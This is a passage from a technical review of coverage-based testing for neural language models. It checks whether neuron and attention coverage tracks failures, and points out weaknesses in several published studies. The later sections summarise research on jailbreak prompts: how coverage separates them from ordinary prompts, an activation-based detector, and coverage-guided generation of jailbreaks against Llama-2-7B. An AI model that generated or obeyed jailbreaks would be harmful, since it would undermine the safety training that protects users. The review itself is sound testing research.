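For whole suites, Guo, Zhao and colleagues found only weak positive or even negative correlations between coverage and how badly the three networks performed. Suites with the same number of inputs had nearly the same coverage, usually within 5 percent, whichever method had generated them. The study could not have detected much of a relationship when coverage varied so little, but the lack of variation also shows how strongly these scores depend on suite size.

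Networks with the same coverage can have very different failure rates. Huang and colleagues generated tests for two versions of the molecule network until temporal coverage reached 95 percent on both. In one version, 37.1 percent of the tests were adversarial examples, and in the other, 1.0 percent. They suggest using such differences to choose the more robust network, but that choice relies on the failure counts, since both versions reached the same coverage.

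Test selection is more relevant to ordinary errors, because the tester chooses which existing inputs people should label. *DeepState* (2022) selects inputs for recurrent networks based on how the network's state changes as it reads them. In its experiments, this method picked out misclassified inputs better than coverage-based selection did. Internal states can therefore help find failures even when coverage criteria based on them do poorly.

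A simple way to test coverage directly would be to draw thousands of random test suites of the same size and check whether those with higher coverage contain more errors or more varied ones. For example, the film-review LSTM in testRNN classified 86.2 percent of its test reviews correctly, so a random suite of 100 reviews would contain about 14 errors. The published evaluations of DeepCruiser, testRNN and RNN-Test do not include this comparison. A 2025 survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues still lists the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. The same test would work on state-space networks, a newer family of sequence models that also carry a state from one step to the next.

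## How are neurons, attention heads and layers covered in a transformer?

A recurrent network passes one hidden state from each step to the next, so testers know which vector to measure. A transformer computes several vectors for every token in every layer, and none of them obviously corresponds to the neurons in an image classifier. The coverage of the same tests therefore depends on which values the tester calls neurons, how the tester combines a neuron's values across the tokens of a text, and whether the tester counts generated tokens as well as input tokens.

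### Which values count as neurons

In each layer, every attention head outputs a vector for each token. The layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix. A feed-forward block then takes each token separately, expands its vector to a greater width, applies a nonlinear function σ and shrinks the result again:

attention output = [head_1, …, head_H] · W_O

feed-forward output = σ(x · W_1 + b_1) · W_2 + b_2

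Ren and colleagues count each number in four of a layer's vectors as a neuron: the joined head outputs, the attention output, the widened feed-forward vector after σ, and the feed-forward output. Their models date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest is a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Its widened vector has 11,008 numbers and the other three have 4,096 each, which makes 23,296 neurons per layer and 745,472 in total. Counting only the widened vector, the closest match to a conventional layer of neurons, would give 352,256.

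Llama's feed-forward block does not quite fit the formula. It computes two vectors of 11,008 numbers, applies σ to one of them and multiplies the two entry by entry. The tester therefore also has to decide whether a neuron's activation is its value before or after the multiplication.

Ren and colleagues do not count queries, keys and values, the vectors a head uses to calculate how much each token draws on the others and what it takes from them, as neurons. They regard these vectors as steps in the attention calculation rather than separate units, but suggest that future criteria should include them because they may help to distinguish errors from harmless noise. Attention weights are not neurons under this definition either, so when a head shifts its attention from one word to another, coverage can change only through the head's output.

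Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to only a few of a layer's feed-forward blocks, called experts. The neurons in the other experts do not run for that token, so an unused expert is much closer to an unexecuted line of code than a neuron that runs but has low activation. The criteria described here come from work on older models without experts and do not count how many experts a test uses.

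### Combining the tokens

A neuron has a separate value for every token, but neuron coverage (NC) and the *DeepGauge* criteria need one value per test. Ren and colleagues average the neuron's values over all input tokens. They took the idea from image networks, where testers often average a filter's outputs over all positions in an image. The average gives one stable number for a text of any length, but it can hide a strong response to a single word.

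The table shows three invented neurons as a model reads "The refund was not approved" and generates "Sorry".

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| refund | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| was | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| not | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| approved | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Sorry (generated) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average over the input | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Maximum over the input | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
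| Maximum over all tokens | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, NC is 1/3 if the tester averages over the input, 2/3 if they take the maximum over the input, and 3/3 if they take the maximum over all tokens. Averaging misses neuron A, which responds to "not" and would matter most to a tester looking for mistakes with negation. In a text of 128 tokens, a single value of 0.9 would raise the average by only 0.007.

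Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, because longer texts give every neuron more chances to pass the threshold. Suppose a neuron passes it on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the other tokens. A 10-token text has about a 10 percent chance of covering the neuron, and a 200-token text has about an 87 percent chance. If the tester also counts generated tokens, a model that gives long answers will have higher coverage than one that gives short answers to the same prompts. This is the same confound as suite size, but with the number of tokens instead of the number of tests.

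### Learning which words matter

*White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) gives each position in the text its own neurons instead of combining tokens. The study used BERT, a 2018 model that reads a whole text at once, and limited the input to 128 tokens. Its word-level neurons are the 768 numbers at each position in the initial embedding and in each of the 12 layers. That makes 128 × 768 × 13, or about 1.28 million neurons, although the paper gives the product as 0.1 million. Its attention-level neurons are the attention weights, one for each pair of positions in each of the 12 heads in each of the 12 layers, or about 2.4 million in total.

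As in k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), they divide each neuron's training range into equal sections and count the sections that the tests hit. A factor λ sets how much attention counts relative to words:

coverage = (word sections hit + λ × attention sections hit) / (all word sections + λ × all attention sections)

Because each position has its own neurons, moving a sentence one word to the right can cover new sections without changing the sentence's meaning. Short texts also leave most neurons unused. A 20-token sentence fills 16 percent of the 128 positions and 2.4 percent of the position pairs.

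Most of these neurons have little to do with any particular task, so Sekhon and colleagues first learn which words and pairs of words matter. They insert an extra layer between BERT's word embeddings and the rest of the model, and train it while keeping BERT's own weights fixed. The layer learns a probability of keeping each word in the vocabulary and a probability that each pair of words interacts. During training, it draws a 0 or 1 from each probability. It then adds information from interacting words to each word's embedding and sets the embeddings of dropped words to zero.

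The training objective has four parts. The first rewards keeping BERT's original prediction, and the second penalizes a large number of interactions. The other two discourage the word and pair probabilities from moving far from 50 percent. Training produces a word mask and a pair mask, both made of zeros and ones. Mask Neuron Coverage (MNCover) uses the formula above but restricts what a test can add to the numerator. A test adds a word section only if the word at that position is in the word mask, and an attention section only if the two words are in the pair mask.

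The masks reflect what affects the model's current predictions, which may differ from what should affect them. If a film-review classifier wrongly ignores "not", dropping the word does not change its predictions, so the word mask is likely to leave it out. Tests with negation would then add little coverage, even though they are the ones that would expose the fault. The masks also treat a word the same way in every context, and learning them requires a single prediction task, which a chatbot does not have.

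The number of attention pairs becomes very large in longer texts. A Llama model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a 4,096-token text has about 8.6 billion attention weights across all heads.

### Heads, neurons and uncertainty in LeCov

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, summarize each head with a few statistics instead of counting pairs. They defined nine criteria for models that generate text and applied them to Llama 2 and Vicuna models, which newer models have since replaced. A head's output at one generation step is a vector with entries v_1 to v_d, and they calculate four numbers from it:

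mean: μ = average of v_i

variance: σ² = average of (v_i − μ)²

skewness = average of (v_i − μ)³ / σ³

kurtosis = average of (v_i − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

(Here σ is the standard deviation, not the function in the feed-forward block.) Skewness measures how lopsided the values are, and kurtosis how much the variance comes from a few extreme values. For each statistic, the tester divides the range between a lower and an upper limit into *k* sections. A section counts as covered if the head's statistic falls in it at any generation step of any test:

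coverage = (sections hit, summed over all heads) / (k × number of heads)

This gives four separate criteria, one for each statistic. Four short vectors show what they can distinguish:

| Head output | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, −1, −1) | 0 | 3 | 1.15 | 2.33 |
| (−1, −1, 3, −1) | 0 | 3 | 1.15 | 2.33 |
| (−3, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 3 | −1.15 | 2.33 |
| (1.73, 1.73, −1.73, −1.73) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

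The mean and variance criteria do not distinguish between the four outputs. Skewness separates the third and fourth from the others, but none of the statistics separates the first two, because none depends on the order of the entries. That order affects the model's computation, since W_O applies different weights to each entry. A head can therefore pass on completely different information without increasing coverage.

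It is also unclear which vector the statistics describe. Xie and colleagues give the output size of one LLaMA-7B head as 4,096, but a single head outputs 128 numbers. The joined outputs of all 32 heads in a layer contain 4,096.

LeCov's three neuron criteria apply to feed-forward neurons and count generation steps:

- Instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) is the share of neurons that exceed a threshold at one or more steps, which is NC with the maximum over steps.
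- Instant top-k neuron coverage (ITNC) is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer at one or more steps.
- Frequent hyperactive neuron coverage (FHNC) is the share of neurons that exceed the threshold at more than *r* steps of the same answer.

FHNC ignores brief spikes, but it still favors long answers. With *r* = 5, no answer of five steps or fewer can cover anything.

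The last two criteria use the model's output probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all tokens)

Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when it is split equally between two tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits. Entropy coverage divides this range into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. Likelihood coverage does the same with the average likelihood of the output. Both have *k* sections for the whole model, whereas each attention criterion has *k* sections per head. A false answer that the model gives confidently adds nothing to entropy coverage if easy questions have already covered the low-entropy sections.

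### Links between layers

All the criteria so far measure values at separate places in the network. Zhenlan Ji objects in *DL_CC*, the code repository for causality-aware coverage (CC), that such criteria do not represent how one neuron influences later ones. Ji's doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), treats a network as a graph of causes and effects and measures how many of its links a test suite exercises.

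Ren and colleagues describe the calculation. Each neuron is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from it to every neuron it feeds in the next layer. Coverage is the share of arrows for which the tests reveal an influence:

CC = (arrows recovered from the test data) / (all arrows in the network)

To check an arrow from neuron *x* to neuron *y*, the tester cannot simply see whether the two rise and fall together, because other neurons that feed *y* may be correlated with *x*. The method first weakens those neurons. If v_i is one of them, its share of the total covariance with *x* is

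α_i = |cov(v_i, x)| / (sum of |cov(v_j, x)| over all j)

and the method replaces v_i with (1 − α_i) × v_i. For example, three neurons whose covariances with *x* are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep 40, 70 and 90 percent of their values. The method then recomputes *y* from *x* and the weakened values and applies a statistical test of independence. If the recomputed *y* still depends on *x*, the arrow is covered.

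Researchers developed this method for image classifiers, and it fits transformers less well. A transformer adds each block's output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a neuron can influence layers far beyond the next one. Averaging over tokens causes another problem. If a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, inputs of −2 and 2 give an average output of 1, but their average input, 0, gives an output of 0. Recomputing *y* from averaged values can therefore give a value that the network never produced.

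Each of the 4,096 numbers entering one Llama feed-forward block connects to each of 11,008 values inside the block, which makes about 45 million arrows. Ren and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by using only three layers, which earlier work had found sufficient.

### Memory and computing time

Neural coverage (NLC) needs the covariance between every pair of neurons in a layer, so its memory grows with the square of the layer's width. For one widened feed-forward layer in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model,

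11,008 × 11,008 = 121,176,064 entries

At four bytes per entry, one matrix takes about 485 megabytes, and 32 layers need about 15.5 gigabytes. The model's weights take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the tester also treats the three narrower vectors in each layer as separate layers, their matrices add 6.4 gigabytes. The covariance of A with B equals that of B with A, so storing each pair once would cut the storage for the matrices almost in half.

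The table compares memory for the 745,472 neurons in Ren and colleagues' definition, assuming four bytes per number and one bit per yes-or-no record. NBC stands for neuron boundary coverage. The last two rows apply to only a small part of the model.

| Criterion | What the tester stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| NC | One record per neuron | 0.1 MB |
| NBC | Two limits and two records per neuron | 6 MB |
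| KMNC, *k* = 100 | Two limits and 100 records per neuron | 15 MB |
| CC, three layers | Up to three covariance matrices | Up to 1.5 GB |
| NLC | A covariance matrix for each of 128 vectors | 22 GB |
| Combinations of three neurons, one wide layer | Eight on-off patterns per combination | 222 GB |
| Three-neuron paths, one feed-forward block | Eight on-off patterns per path | 185 GB |

The arithmetic in NLC is less of an obstacle than the memory. Yuan and colleagues update each matrix from a new batch of tests without revisiting the old ones. If the old tests A and new tests B have sizes *a* and *b*, means μ_A and μ_B, and covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B, the combined matrix is

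Σ = (a Σ_A + b Σ_B) / (a + b) + a b (μ_A − μ_B)(μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ / (a + b)²

The computation needed for an update grows with the square of the number of neurons, not linearly as they state, because each layer's matrix has an entry for every pair. Even so, if the tester averages over tokens, updating the 32 wide matrices takes about 4 billion multiplications per input, less than the roughly 7 billion the model uses to process a single token.

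Yuan and colleagues divide each layer's total by the square of the layer's width before adding the totals into one NLC score, so that wide layers don't dominate just because of their size. Kim and colleagues found that one layer could still dominate the score, and showed that very different patterns of correlation can have the same total. They propose using the determinant of the matrix instead, which measures the volume that the activations fill. But the determinant is zero unless there are more tests than neurons. A layer with 11,008 neurons would need at least 11,009 tests, and Ren and colleagues' basic test suites have 5,000.

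Running time also depends on how the code is written. Yuan and colleagues found that existing tools spent over 80 percent of testing time calculating coverage, mostly in slow loops. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

Ren and colleagues timed searches that generated 10,000 altered texts. On classification tasks, the search took about 97 seconds with NC, 115 with NBC, 157 with strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) and 265 with all three. On translation and summarization, the times ranged from 36 minutes with NC to just over two hours with all three. The models for these two tasks are larger and generate whole texts, which accounts for much of the difference. They report no time for random search, so the share of the search time due to coverage is unknown.

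### Why combinations and paths are out of reach

Counting combinations of neurons would address the objection that coverage ignores the overall pattern of activity. Combinatorial testing coverage records which neurons in a group are on and which are off. A group of *t* neurons has 2^t possible patterns, and a layer of *n* neurons has "*n* choose *t*" groups. A layer of 11,008 neurons has about 61 million pairs and 222 billion groups of three. Each group of three has eight possible patterns, so there are about 1.8 trillion patterns for groups of three in that layer alone.

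Path coverage tracks paths made of one neuron from each of several consecutive layers, so the number of paths is the product of the layers' widths. One Llama layer has 4,096 × 11,008 × 4,096 paths, or about 185 billion, from the attention output through the widened vector to the feed-forward output, and each further step multiplies that total by thousands.

Sign-sign coverage has fewer items, but its condition is very hard to meet in large models. It requires two tests between which one neuron in a layer changes sign, every other neuron in that layer keeps its sign, and a neuron in the next layer changes sign. Two different texts will almost never differ in the sign of exactly one neuron out of thousands. Checking every pair among 5,000 tests would also take about 12.5 million comparisons.

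*NPC* (2022) reduces the number of paths by keeping only the neurons that matter most to each decision. It builds a decision graph from an explanation of the network's outputs and measures how many of the graph's paths the tests follow. Ren and colleagues excluded it because its explanation technique needs the model's weights and gradients, and works only on models that choose from a fixed set of answers.

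### Ranges without the training data

KMNC, NBC and SNAC depend on each neuron's range of values over the training data. As with state coverage, this is a problem for language models, because their training text is often secret or too large to run through the model again. Xie and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The backward pass in training takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so running the finished model over the same text once would take about a third of the original computation.

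A smaller reference sample is the obvious substitute, but the sample's size then largely determines the score. Suppose a tester takes *N* reference inputs and *M* tests from the same source. Each of the *N* + *M* inputs is equally likely to give a neuron its highest value, so the expected share of neurons that exceed the reference maximum is

expected SNAC = M / (M + N)

With 5,000 tests, this is 83 percent for 1,000 reference inputs, 50 percent for 5,000 and 4 percent for 120,000. The same reasoning applies to NBC. These scores arise by chance, even when none of the tests is unusual.

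In Ren and colleagues' classification experiments, 5,000 ordinary test inputs had SNAC scores of 45 percent on Llama 2 and 50 percent on both BERT and the text-to-text model T5. A reference sample about as large as the test suite would produce roughly these scores by chance. The researchers call their sample sizes of 1,000 and 5,000 a subjective compromise between stable results and less computation, and leave a better way of choosing reference data to future work. KMNC scores also depend on sample size, because a larger sample widens each neuron's range, which tends to lower the score of the same tests.

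Developers usually fine-tune a classifier such as BERT on a dataset for one task. A tester can take the ranges from that dataset, but those ranges describe normal behavior on that task only. No dataset represents everything a general-purpose assistant may be asked.

### Access to the model

Yuan and colleagues distinguish gray-box criteria, which need only activations, from white-box criteria, which also need weights and gradients. NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, NLC and LeCov's attention and neuron criteria are gray-box. MNCover also needs gradients that pass through the model to train its masks. CC needs no gradients, but it does need the weights to recompute a neuron from altered inputs.

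Ren and colleagues could therefore study only models with downloadable weights. Outside testers of a closed model usually see only the text it returns, so they can't compute any of the internal criteria. They could compute LeCov's entropy coverage if the provider also returned the full set of token probabilities, or estimate it from the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. For the other criteria, the developer would have to run the tests or give outsiders access to the model's activations.

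## Does coverage of a transformer rise with the failures its tests find?

Adding failing inputs to a test suite raises a transformer's coverage, but adding harmless variations of the same texts raises it almost as much. The best evidence is an October 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, which they call the first systematic evaluation of neuron coverage on transformer language models. Evaluations of LeCov, Mask Neuron Coverage and coverage on jailbreak prompts report better results, but most of these results are not about whether suites with more coverage find more failures.

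### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues studied six model families (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama and T5) with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for four classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic, and also tested translation and summarization. For classification, they took 5,000 test inputs that the model classified correctly, divided equally among the classes. From each input they made a noise version, in which a small change to a character or word left the model's answer the same, and an adversarial version, in which changes made the answer wrong.

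Adding the adversarial inputs to the originals raised most scores. On Llama-2, neuron boundary coverage (NBC) rose from 0.450 to between 0.616 and 0.675, depending on the tool that altered the texts. The *DeepGauge* experiments measured only the increase from adding adversarial inputs, but Ren and colleagues also measured the increase from adding the noise inputs instead. The table shows both increases for some criteria. Decoder-only models, such as Llama and GPT-2, generate text from left to right. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text at once, and the encoder-decoder model T5 combines both designs.

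| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise | Errors | Encoder-only: noise | Errors | Encoder-decoder: noise | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| KMNC, *k* = 100 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| NBC | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.199 |
| SNAC | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
| NLC | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.033 | −0.028 |
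| CC | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

For decoder-only models, noise raised NBC by 0.216 and errors raised it by 0.221. For the encoder-decoder model, noise raised NBC more than errors did. Neural coverage (NLC) fell in every case, even when the added inputs were failures. This supports the objection by Kim and colleagues that NLC can drop as a test suite grows.

Two results for decoder-only models are more favorable to coverage. Errors raised neuron coverage (NC) at the highest threshold twice as much as noise did, and raised causality-aware coverage (CC) six times as much. But both increases were small in absolute terms, and neither advantage was nearly as large on the other designs.

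The paper gives two figures for how much more errors raise coverage than noise does, on average. The abstract, introduction and summary of findings give 0.32 percent, while the results text gives 0.28 percent. The second figure comes from total increases of 2.849 for errors and 2.757 for noise across 33 combinations of criterion and model type. Dividing the difference by 33 gives 0.0028, or 0.28 percentage points of coverage per combination. However, the individual increases in the paper's table add up to only 1.596 and 1.520, which would make the advantage 0.23 points. With either pair of totals, noise raises coverage at least 95 percent as much as errors do.

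To check whether the small advantage was consistent, Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five random subsamples and ran paired t-tests. In seven of the 33 combinations, coverage was already too close to its maximum to change. Errors had a statistically significant advantage (p < 0.05) in 16 of the other 26, but in none of the six that used NLC or its variant NLC+. A significant difference is one that recurs across subsamples, but it may still be too small to be useful. For NBC on decoder-only models, the difference was half a percentage point (p = 0.020).

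The comparison may even overstate the effect of errors. An adversarial search keeps altering a text until the model fails, so its changes may be larger than the noise. Ren and colleagues describe the two kinds of change as similar but do not report matching the number of words changed. But averaging over tokens may hide the model's response to a single altered word, so another way of combining tokens might separate errors from noise better.

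They also did not add another 5,000 unaltered texts for comparison. If the original inputs and the reference sample come from the same source, doubling the number of inputs would raise a SNAC score of 45.1 percent to about 62 percent by chance. Much of the increase may therefore come from the larger number of inputs rather than from errors or noise.

### Variety at equal size

Coverage was a much better measure of how varied a test suite is. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites of slightly altered copies of a small sample of them, one equally large and one larger. (The sample is 500 texts according to the paper's definition and 100 according to its discussion.) They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller suite of copies lowest.

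The abstract reports this order in 26 of 33 classification cases. The summary of findings adds translation and summarization and reports it in 44 of 56 cases, but the tables contain 22 cases for those two tasks, so the total should be 55. One of the 26 cases was also wrongly counted as a success, since NLC+ on T5 was 0.479 for the originals and 0.481 for the larger suite of copies. The corrected counts are 25 of 33 and 43 of 55.

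However, the expected order partly reflects suite size, because the larger suite of copies should usually outscore the smaller one under any criterion that never falls as tests are added. The originals and the smaller suite of copies have the same number of texts, so comparing them avoids this problem. The originals scored higher in 52 of the 55 cases and tied in the other three, where NC was already above 99 percent. On Llama-2, for example, SNAC was 45.1 percent for the originals and 26.5 percent for the copies. Kim and colleagues' doubts about the order assumed in the 2023 experiments apply less here, since 5,000 different texts are clearly more varied than 5,000 near-copies of a few hundred.

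The results for class balance are similar. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 inputs from a single class with 5,000 divided equally between two classes. The two-class suite scored higher in 31 of 33 cases and tied in the other two, if 0.11 in the table is a misprint for 0.011, as it appears to be. Ren and colleagues count 30 of 33 because they also require that 5,000 inputs from one class score higher than 2,500 did. On Llama-2, doubling the single-class inputs to 5,000 raised NBC only from 31.3 to 32.7 percent, while the two-class suite reached 45.0 percent.

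Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with LeCov. They generated suites of 1,000 tests from questions in one, two, three or all of the categories in TruthfulQA. When the questions came from all the categories instead of one, the share of Llama-2-7B's neurons that were among the most active in their layer at some step rose from 18.8 to 32.1 percent. Coverage by the skewness of attention outputs rose from 9.2 to 19.1 percent. Instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) was already 90.8 percent with one category and rose to 99.6 percent with all of them.

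### Using coverage to search for failures

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for new tests. Starting with 1,000 texts, the search replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words until it had produced 10,000 new texts. If an altered text raised coverage, the search kept it for further changes. For translation and summarization, they measured the fall in BLEU, a score based on how much the model's output overlaps with a reference text.

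| Search | Classification failures per 10,000 texts | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | 7.11% |
| Guided by NC | 1,604 | 7.56% |
| Guided by NBC | 1,815 | 7.94% |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 | 7.61% |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 10.65% |

The combined search raised the share of texts that caused failures from 15.89 to 20.45 percent. The 4.56 in the abstract is this increase in percentage points, which is a relative increase of 29 percent. The introduction gives the gain as 3.35 percent, which does not match any of the results.

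Coverage may not explain the whole gain. The guided searches can build up several changes in one text, whereas the random baseline seems to alter only the starting texts. Ren and colleagues matched the searches by the number of texts but gave no running time for the random one. It is also unclear why the combination succeeded. Any text that raises SNAC also raises NBC, so adding SNAC to a search that already uses NC and NBC should not change which texts it keeps. The improvement over NBC alone must then come from NC, but the search guided only by NC found just 15 more failures than random changes did. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance may have played a part.

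Xie and colleagues' evaluation of LeCov has a better control, a random search that also keeps altered prompts but chooses them by chance. They counted false answers to questions and toxic continuations of text as failures. Across four datasets, the guided searches averaged a success rate of 76 percent on Llama-2-7B and 49 percent on Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama, compared with 57 and 43 percent for the three baselines. On one set of questions, IHNC reached 86 percent on Llama-2-7B, while random selection reached 60 percent and the best other baseline, a genetic algorithm designed to produce jailbreak prompts, reached 70 percent.

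These are the most encouraging results for coverage guidance on transformers, but some of the failures may be faults in the questions. The search deletes, inserts and swaps words at random, which can make a question unanswerable or change its correct answer. An automatic judge then decides whether the model's answer is false. Answer length could also explain part of the advantage, since longer answers raise IHNC and have more room for a false statement. Xie and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so it is unclear whether guidance found new weaknesses or just prompts that produce longer answers.

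Random search is also a weak baseline. Yan and colleagues found that a coverage-driven method uncovered fewer defects in image networks than a gradient-based one. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) re-examined this result in a replication study.

### Ordinary prompts and jailbreaks

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) compared coverage on jailbreaks and ordinary prompts in four models, ranging from OPT-125M to Gemma-2-27B. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added either 500 paraphrases of those prompts or 500 jailbreaks. In a second set of suites, they replaced 500 of the ordinary prompts instead, which kept the size at 1,500.

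The table shows the change in coverage, averaged across the four models and measured in the attention layers at the last token of the prompt. Besides NC and NLC, it includes top-k neuron coverage (TKNC); TKNP, which counts distinct patterns of most-active neurons; and TensorFuzz coverage (TFC), which counts clusters of similar activations.

| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Jailbreaks added | Paraphrases as replacements | Jailbreaks as replacements |
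|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | +3.2% | +15.2% | −4.0% | +10.7% |
| TKNC | +7.5% | +17.4% | −5.6% | +5.6% |
| TKNP | +33.0% | +33.0% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| TFC | +24.1% | +45.9% | −5.6% | +15.9% |
| NLC | +2.8% | +44.0% | +0.7% | +41.0% |

As on image networks, TKNP is little more than a count of inputs. It rose by a third, in line with the size of the suite, whether the new prompts were paraphrases or jailbreaks. The average for NLC is also misleading, because adding jailbreaks raised NLC by 109 percent on OPT-125M but only 5 percent on Llama-2-7B. Zhou and colleagues consider NC and TKNC the most effective criteria because these distinguished the two kinds of prompt most consistently across models. However, the researchers set the NC threshold separately for each model, at values from 0.1 to 50, so NC's consistency depends partly on tuning.

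The study compared layers by subtracting the increase in coverage from paraphrases from the increase from jailbreaks. For NC, this difference was between 6.0 and 19.3 percent in the attention layers and between 0.8 and 4.3 percent in the feed-forward layers. TKNC also distinguished the two kinds of prompt better in the attention layers, except on Llama-2. In the feed-forward layers, the effect nearly disappeared when suite size was held constant: replacing 500 ordinary prompts with jailbreaks changed NC by an average of −0.5 percent and TKNC by +0.8 percent. Within the attention layers, NC distinguished the prompts best over a continuous range, such as the 5th to the 21st of Llama-2's 32 layers, while TKNC varied less with depth.

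Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage as the models generated their first ten tokens. On the three larger models, the difference in coverage between jailbreaks and paraphrases shrank as the answer got longer. The researchers recommend measuring at the last token of the prompt, which saves computation because the model does not have to generate anything.

### Why recognizing a jailbreak is a different task

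These results show that jailbreaks produce different activations from ordinary prompts, not that higher coverage reveals more failures. The difference is greatest before the model starts writing, when there is no harmful answer yet. It also appears in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, which have no safety training to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreaks may explain some of the difference in these two models. If so, unusual but harmless prompts might raise coverage just as much. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding benign prompts to a suite of harmful ones raised neuron-level coverage more than adding successful jailbreaks did.

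Zhou and colleagues counted the active neurons in each attention layer and trained a small network on these counts to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, using 2,500 of each. Across three models and six datasets, the network classified an average of 93.61 percent of prompts correctly. It was less accurate on some unfamiliar prompts. On Pythia-12B, for example, it mistook about 18 percent of ordinary TruthfulQA questions for jailbreaks.

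The detector classifies each prompt separately by its resemblance to labeled examples, whereas adequacy depends on what the whole suite leaves out. If a suite consisted of 1,000 rewordings of the same jailbreak, a good detector would flag them all, but the suite would test only one weakness. The model might also give dangerous medical advice in reply to an ordinary question. Nothing about that question would lead the detector to flag it, and an adequacy measure would be useful only if it could show that the suite contained no questions like it.

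Zhou and colleagues also tried using coverage to generate jailbreaks for Llama-2-7B. In the first round, before the guided search had used coverage to select any prompts to build on, it had 6 successes and a random search had 2. That threefold lead must have come from something other than coverage, probably chance. By the fifth round, the guided search had 32 successes and the random search had 12, so the ratio was no higher than in the first round.

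### Shrinking and ordering test suites

Coverage could still save work by identifying redundant tests. Sekhon and colleagues tried this with tests from CheckList, a tool that generates sentences to check behaviors such as whether a sentiment classifier handles typos or changed names. They started with 1,500 tests for each of 23 behaviors and discarded every test that did not raise Mask Neuron Coverage (MNCover) by a chosen amount. The suites shrank by an average of 63.6 percent on BERT and 63.0 percent on RoBERTa. Filtering by coverage without the learned masks shrank them by 63.0 percent on both models, so the masks made almost no difference to suite size.

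Sekhon and colleagues say the smaller suites retain failing tests. They report that the share of tests that failed rose by an average of 13.78 percentage points on BERT and 7.29 on RoBERTa. For these averages, they used whichever of ten thresholds gave the highest failure rate for each behavior, a choice a tester could make only by already knowing which tests fail. Averaged over all ten thresholds, the share rose by 1.55 points on BERT and fell by 1.85 points on RoBERTa.

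Some of the best results must also come from very small suites. On BERT, 5.14 percent of the tests with changed names failed before filtering, and the best threshold raised the failure rate to 100 percent. The suite left at that threshold can therefore contain at most 5.14 percent of the original tests, whereas the average reduction reported for that behavior would leave 37 percent.

The average figures suggest that filtering discards most of the failing tests. On average across the 23 behaviors, about 30 percent of BERT's tests failed before filtering. If 1,000 tests include 303 failures and the tester keeps 364 tests with a failure rate of 31.9 percent, 116 failures remain, compared with about 110 if the tester kept 364 tests at random. The discarded failures may be near-copies of the remaining ones, since CheckList reuses the same templates, but Sekhon and colleagues do not count distinct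 faults.

Another experiment measured how many tests a suite needs to reach a given level of coverage. Discarding tests that added no coverage reduced the number by about 29 percent. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 71 percent, but this appears to be the share of tests that remained.) Reaching the same coverage with fewer tests is useful only if coverage is a good target.

Selecting extra training data with MNCover worked no better than choosing it at random. On film reviews, accuracy was 90.41 percent with the selected data and 90.45 percent with the same amount of randomly chosen data. On pairs of questions, the figures were 91.03 and 90.96 percent.

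Another way to save work is to run the most promising tests first. Zhou and colleagues gave a prompt high priority if it raised coverage more than an average paraphrase did. This rule separated 500 jailbreaks from 500 paraphrases with 84 to 91 percent accuracy, depending on the model. The experiment did not check whether the rule could distinguish jailbreaks that succeed from those the model resists, which would matter more to a tester who already has a collection of jailbreaks.

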